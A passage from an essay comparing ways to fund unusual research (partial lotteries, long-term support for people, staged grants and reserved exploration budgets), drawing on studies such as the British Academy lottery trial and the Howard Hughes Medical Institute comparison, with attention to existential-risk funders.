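The philosopher Shahar Avin supported funding lotteries with a simulation based on Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape of research approaches. He added a central funder and let the value of each approach change as people worked on it. A discovery makes repeating the same work much less valuable, and it can open up valuable new approaches elsewhere. A funder that always picks the best-looking proposals tends to keep researchers on approaches they already know, and in some versions of the model, choosing at random did better. But the landscape contains no dangerous projects, so the model can't show whether a lottery works well for proposals that could do harm.

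A lottery helps an unorthodox proposal only if the proposal scores well enough to enter the draw. For example, one proposal might receive scores of 6, 6 and 6, and another 9, 3 and 3. If the threshold is an average score of 4, both enter and have the same chance of winning. If the threshold is 6, the second proposal is excluded because its average is 5.

SmartyGrants' *Grants go random to beat bias* names several funders that have used lotteries, including the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany for its Experiment! grants and the Health Research Council of New Zealand for its Explorer Grants. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses chance only to break ties. Limiting chance to ties preserves the most information from reviewers, but it gives the least help to proposals they disagree about.

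The British Academy began a larger trial in 2022 with its small grants for the humanities and social sciences. Its fellows check whether each application is good enough, and about 60% pass and enter the draw. The academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the pool of applicants grew by about 70%. The share of applications from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. Both shares rose by six percentage points, so most of the change in awards probably came from who applied rather than from the draw.

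Rejected applicants also seem to accept the decision more readily, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it needs more time to learn what research the grants produced. The results so far cover who applies and who wins, but not whether the winning ideas are more original. The grants are only £10,000, and a lottery for million-dollar projects might meet more resistance.

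### Funding people for longer

A funder can also choose a person, fund them for several years and let them decide what to study. James Rothman, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2013, said he had five years of failure before his first sign of success.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2011 study by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, which compared how the work of two groups of American biomedical scientists changed. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute had appointed 73 of the scientists for renewable five-year terms, tolerated early failure and let them change direction. The other 393 had won prestigious early-career awards but relied mainly on the NIH, whose grants were shorter and tied to specific projects. Because the institute didn't choose people at random, the researchers gave more weight to scientists in the comparison group whose careers and publications before the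 appointments were similar to those of the institute's scientists.

Scientists with the institute's support published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. They also had 35% more flops, which the study defined as papers cited less than the author's least-cited earlier work. If the institute had just picked better scientists, one would expect more hits but not more flops. The increase in both suggests that its support led people to take more risks.

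The matching can't remove every difference, though. The institute may have noticed promise that didn't appear in publication records, and its support also brought prestige and generous funding. The scientists were already outstanding, so the study is weak evidence for giving five years of freedom to a newcomer with a strange theory.

Failing to win a grant may push researchers towards more conventional work. Franzoni and colleagues report that young scientists who reached the second stage of a European Research Council competition but failed there were later less likely than the winners to produce novel papers. The rejected scientists may have learned that risk-taking isn't rewarded, or may have had less money for risky research.

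Existential risk groups often face unpredictable annual funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which expects to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in its 2026 rounds, recommended $54,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2024 and $1,607,000 in 2025. Over the same period, its recommendation for ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, fell from $113,000 to $30,000. Applicants' needs and requests may have changed, and they usually have other donors, but swings like these still make it hard for a group to hire someone for a ten-year project.

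Much of the money in 2025, about $9.7 million, also took the form of matching pledges, which the fund pays only if an organisation raises money elsewhere. Nearly all of PIBBSS's recommendation was a matching pledge, so PIBBSS needed $994,000 from other donors to collect the full amount. Matching pledges encourage groups to find several sources of support. But they partly undo the benefit of needing only one enthusiast, because an organisation whose work most donors dislike may win a pledge and never collect it.

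### Small grants first, with the power to stop

A foundation that can't decide whether to spend $1 million on an idea could start with $100,000 and continue only if the early results are good. The first grant would pay for the preliminary data that panels often demand. Franzoni and colleagues note that this demand in effect makes applicants reduce a project's risk before they can get money for it.

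Suppose a funder has ten ideas, one of which is sound, and each costs $1 million to complete. Funding all ten costs $10 million. If spending the first $100,000 on each idea exposes 80% of the unsound ones without rejecting the sound one, the funder will on average continue with 2.8 ideas, and the total cost falls to about $3.5 million.

The saving depends on how well the first stage identifies sound ideas. If sound ideas develop slowly and the early test rejects half of them, the average cost per success rises to about $6.1 million, which is still cheaper than funding everything. A foundation with many good ideas to choose from might accept losing half of them, but one looking for the only solution to a deadly problem should give slow projects more time.

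ARPA-E, the US agency for advanced energy research, gives its programme directors wide powers to change or end projects. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney found that these directors tended to favour proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially when at least one rated the proposal highly. Perhaps directors can take more risks at the start because they can stop projects later. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also relies on programme directors, including in its work on AI safety.

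This method suits engineering, where a funder can test whether a battery reaches a target. A group developing a theory of future AI may have no such target to meet after a year. The funder can still ask for something specific, such as a proof, a clearer statement of the problem or a prediction about current models. The funder should agree in advance which results would end the grant, and avoid renewal conditions as broad as Open Philanthropy's for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

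Stopping a project can also hurt the researcher, who may have left a secure job for it. A few months of pay after a failed stage would make people more willing to try an idea and to admit early that it isn't working.

### Reserving money for exploration

When unusual and familiar proposals compete for the same money, a funder may choose the familiar ones every year. It can prevent this by reserving a fixed share of its budget for exploratory grants. If it reserves 10% and those grants do half as much good per dollar as its other grants, it loses 5% of its expected benefit, but it may learn about approaches that deserve much more money later.

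The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Institute for High-Reward Research* proposes going further by creating a separate US agency, initially with $100 million a year, to fund competent research that other agencies reject because it seems unfashionable or irrelevant. The proposal cites Carol Greider, whose application for work on the enzyme telomerase was rejected by an NIH panel on the day she won a Nobel Prize. It gives several such examples but doesn't count the rejected ideas that deserved rejection. It acknowledges that a more open agency would also fund more bad research.

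A reserve protects the money but doesn't determine which proposals to fund, so the funder still needs one of the other rules. The funder also needs a way for successful projects to leave the reserve. Otherwise a good idea may keep receiving small exploratory grants while the main panel keeps rejecting it. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published their key discovery about messenger RNA in 2005, but as late as 2012 a joint application to use it against brain injuries failed.

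A funder can check whether its exploratory grants are risky by counting how many fail, as Vickers suggested for NASA. In the short term, it can count how often researchers report that they tackled a hard question and haven't found the answer, as suggested in the Federation's proposal.

However, it is not obvious what counts as failure. Franzoni and Stephan point out that an archaeological dig at a known site will almost certainly find something, but the finds may be unimportant. The Human Genome Project's methods were good enough to guarantee eventual success, and the main uncertainty was how long it would take. Auditors who checked only whether these projects produced results would call both safe, and would miss the uncertainty about the dig's value and the genome project's duration.

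Comparing results with the funder's predictions would be a better audit than a quota for failures, which anyone can meet by funding hopeless projects. A batch of 20 projects with a 10% chance each may produce no major success even if the staff judged them correctly. With 50 such projects, the chance of no successes is only about 0.5%, so a complete failure would be strong evidence that the staff were too optimistic. If 40 of the 50 succeeded, either the projects were much more likely to succeed than the staff predicted or the definition of success was too generous.

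### How the rules compare

The rules differ in how well they find unusual ideas, keep out harmful ones and sustain work that shows promise. These ratings are judgements based on how each rule works, since nobody has tested all seven against each other.

| Rule | Finding unusual ideas | Keeping out harmful ones | Sustaining promising work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged scores | Weak when reviewers disagree | A lone warning can disappear in the average | Good if most reviewers like the work |
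| One enthusiast | Strong | Weak without a separate safety check | Depends on the enthusiast returning |
| Individual budgets | Strong if budget holders know different people | Weak, since nobody else has to agree | Often limited by small budgets |
| Partial lottery | Fair, if the threshold is low enough | Depends entirely on the threshold | Weak if each renewal needs another draw |
| Long support for people | Good among people with a strong record | Limited, since their work can change | Strong |
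| Staged grants | Fair, but weak for slow ideas | Good if the danger appears early | Good if the funder keeps money for later stages |
| Reserved share | Protects money but doesn't choose ideas | None by itself | Weak unless projects can move to the main budget |

A funder can offset some of these weaknesses by combining the rules. For example, one enthusiast could approve a small first grant, separate reviewers could check it for possible harm, and the researchers who made real progress could then receive five years of support. The reviewers have to repeat the safety check at each stage, because a harmless theory can lead to a dangerous experiment.

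Most of the evidence for these rules comes from ordinary science. The Howard Hughes study measured success by citations, which are weak evidence of whether work on preventing a catastrophe protects anyone. Findings about who applies or how reviewers behave are more likely to hold for existential risk research, because they don't depend on knowing which projects succeeded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does support work on existential risk, but its announcements list its grants without reporting what they achieved.

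Existential risk funders could run their own experiments, for instance by randomly assigning similar proposals to different selection rules. But if one rule produced a major success in 10% of grants and another in 20%, a funder would need about 200 grants under each rule to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At 20 grants a year across both rules, that would take 20 years, even if everyone agreed on which projects had succeeded.
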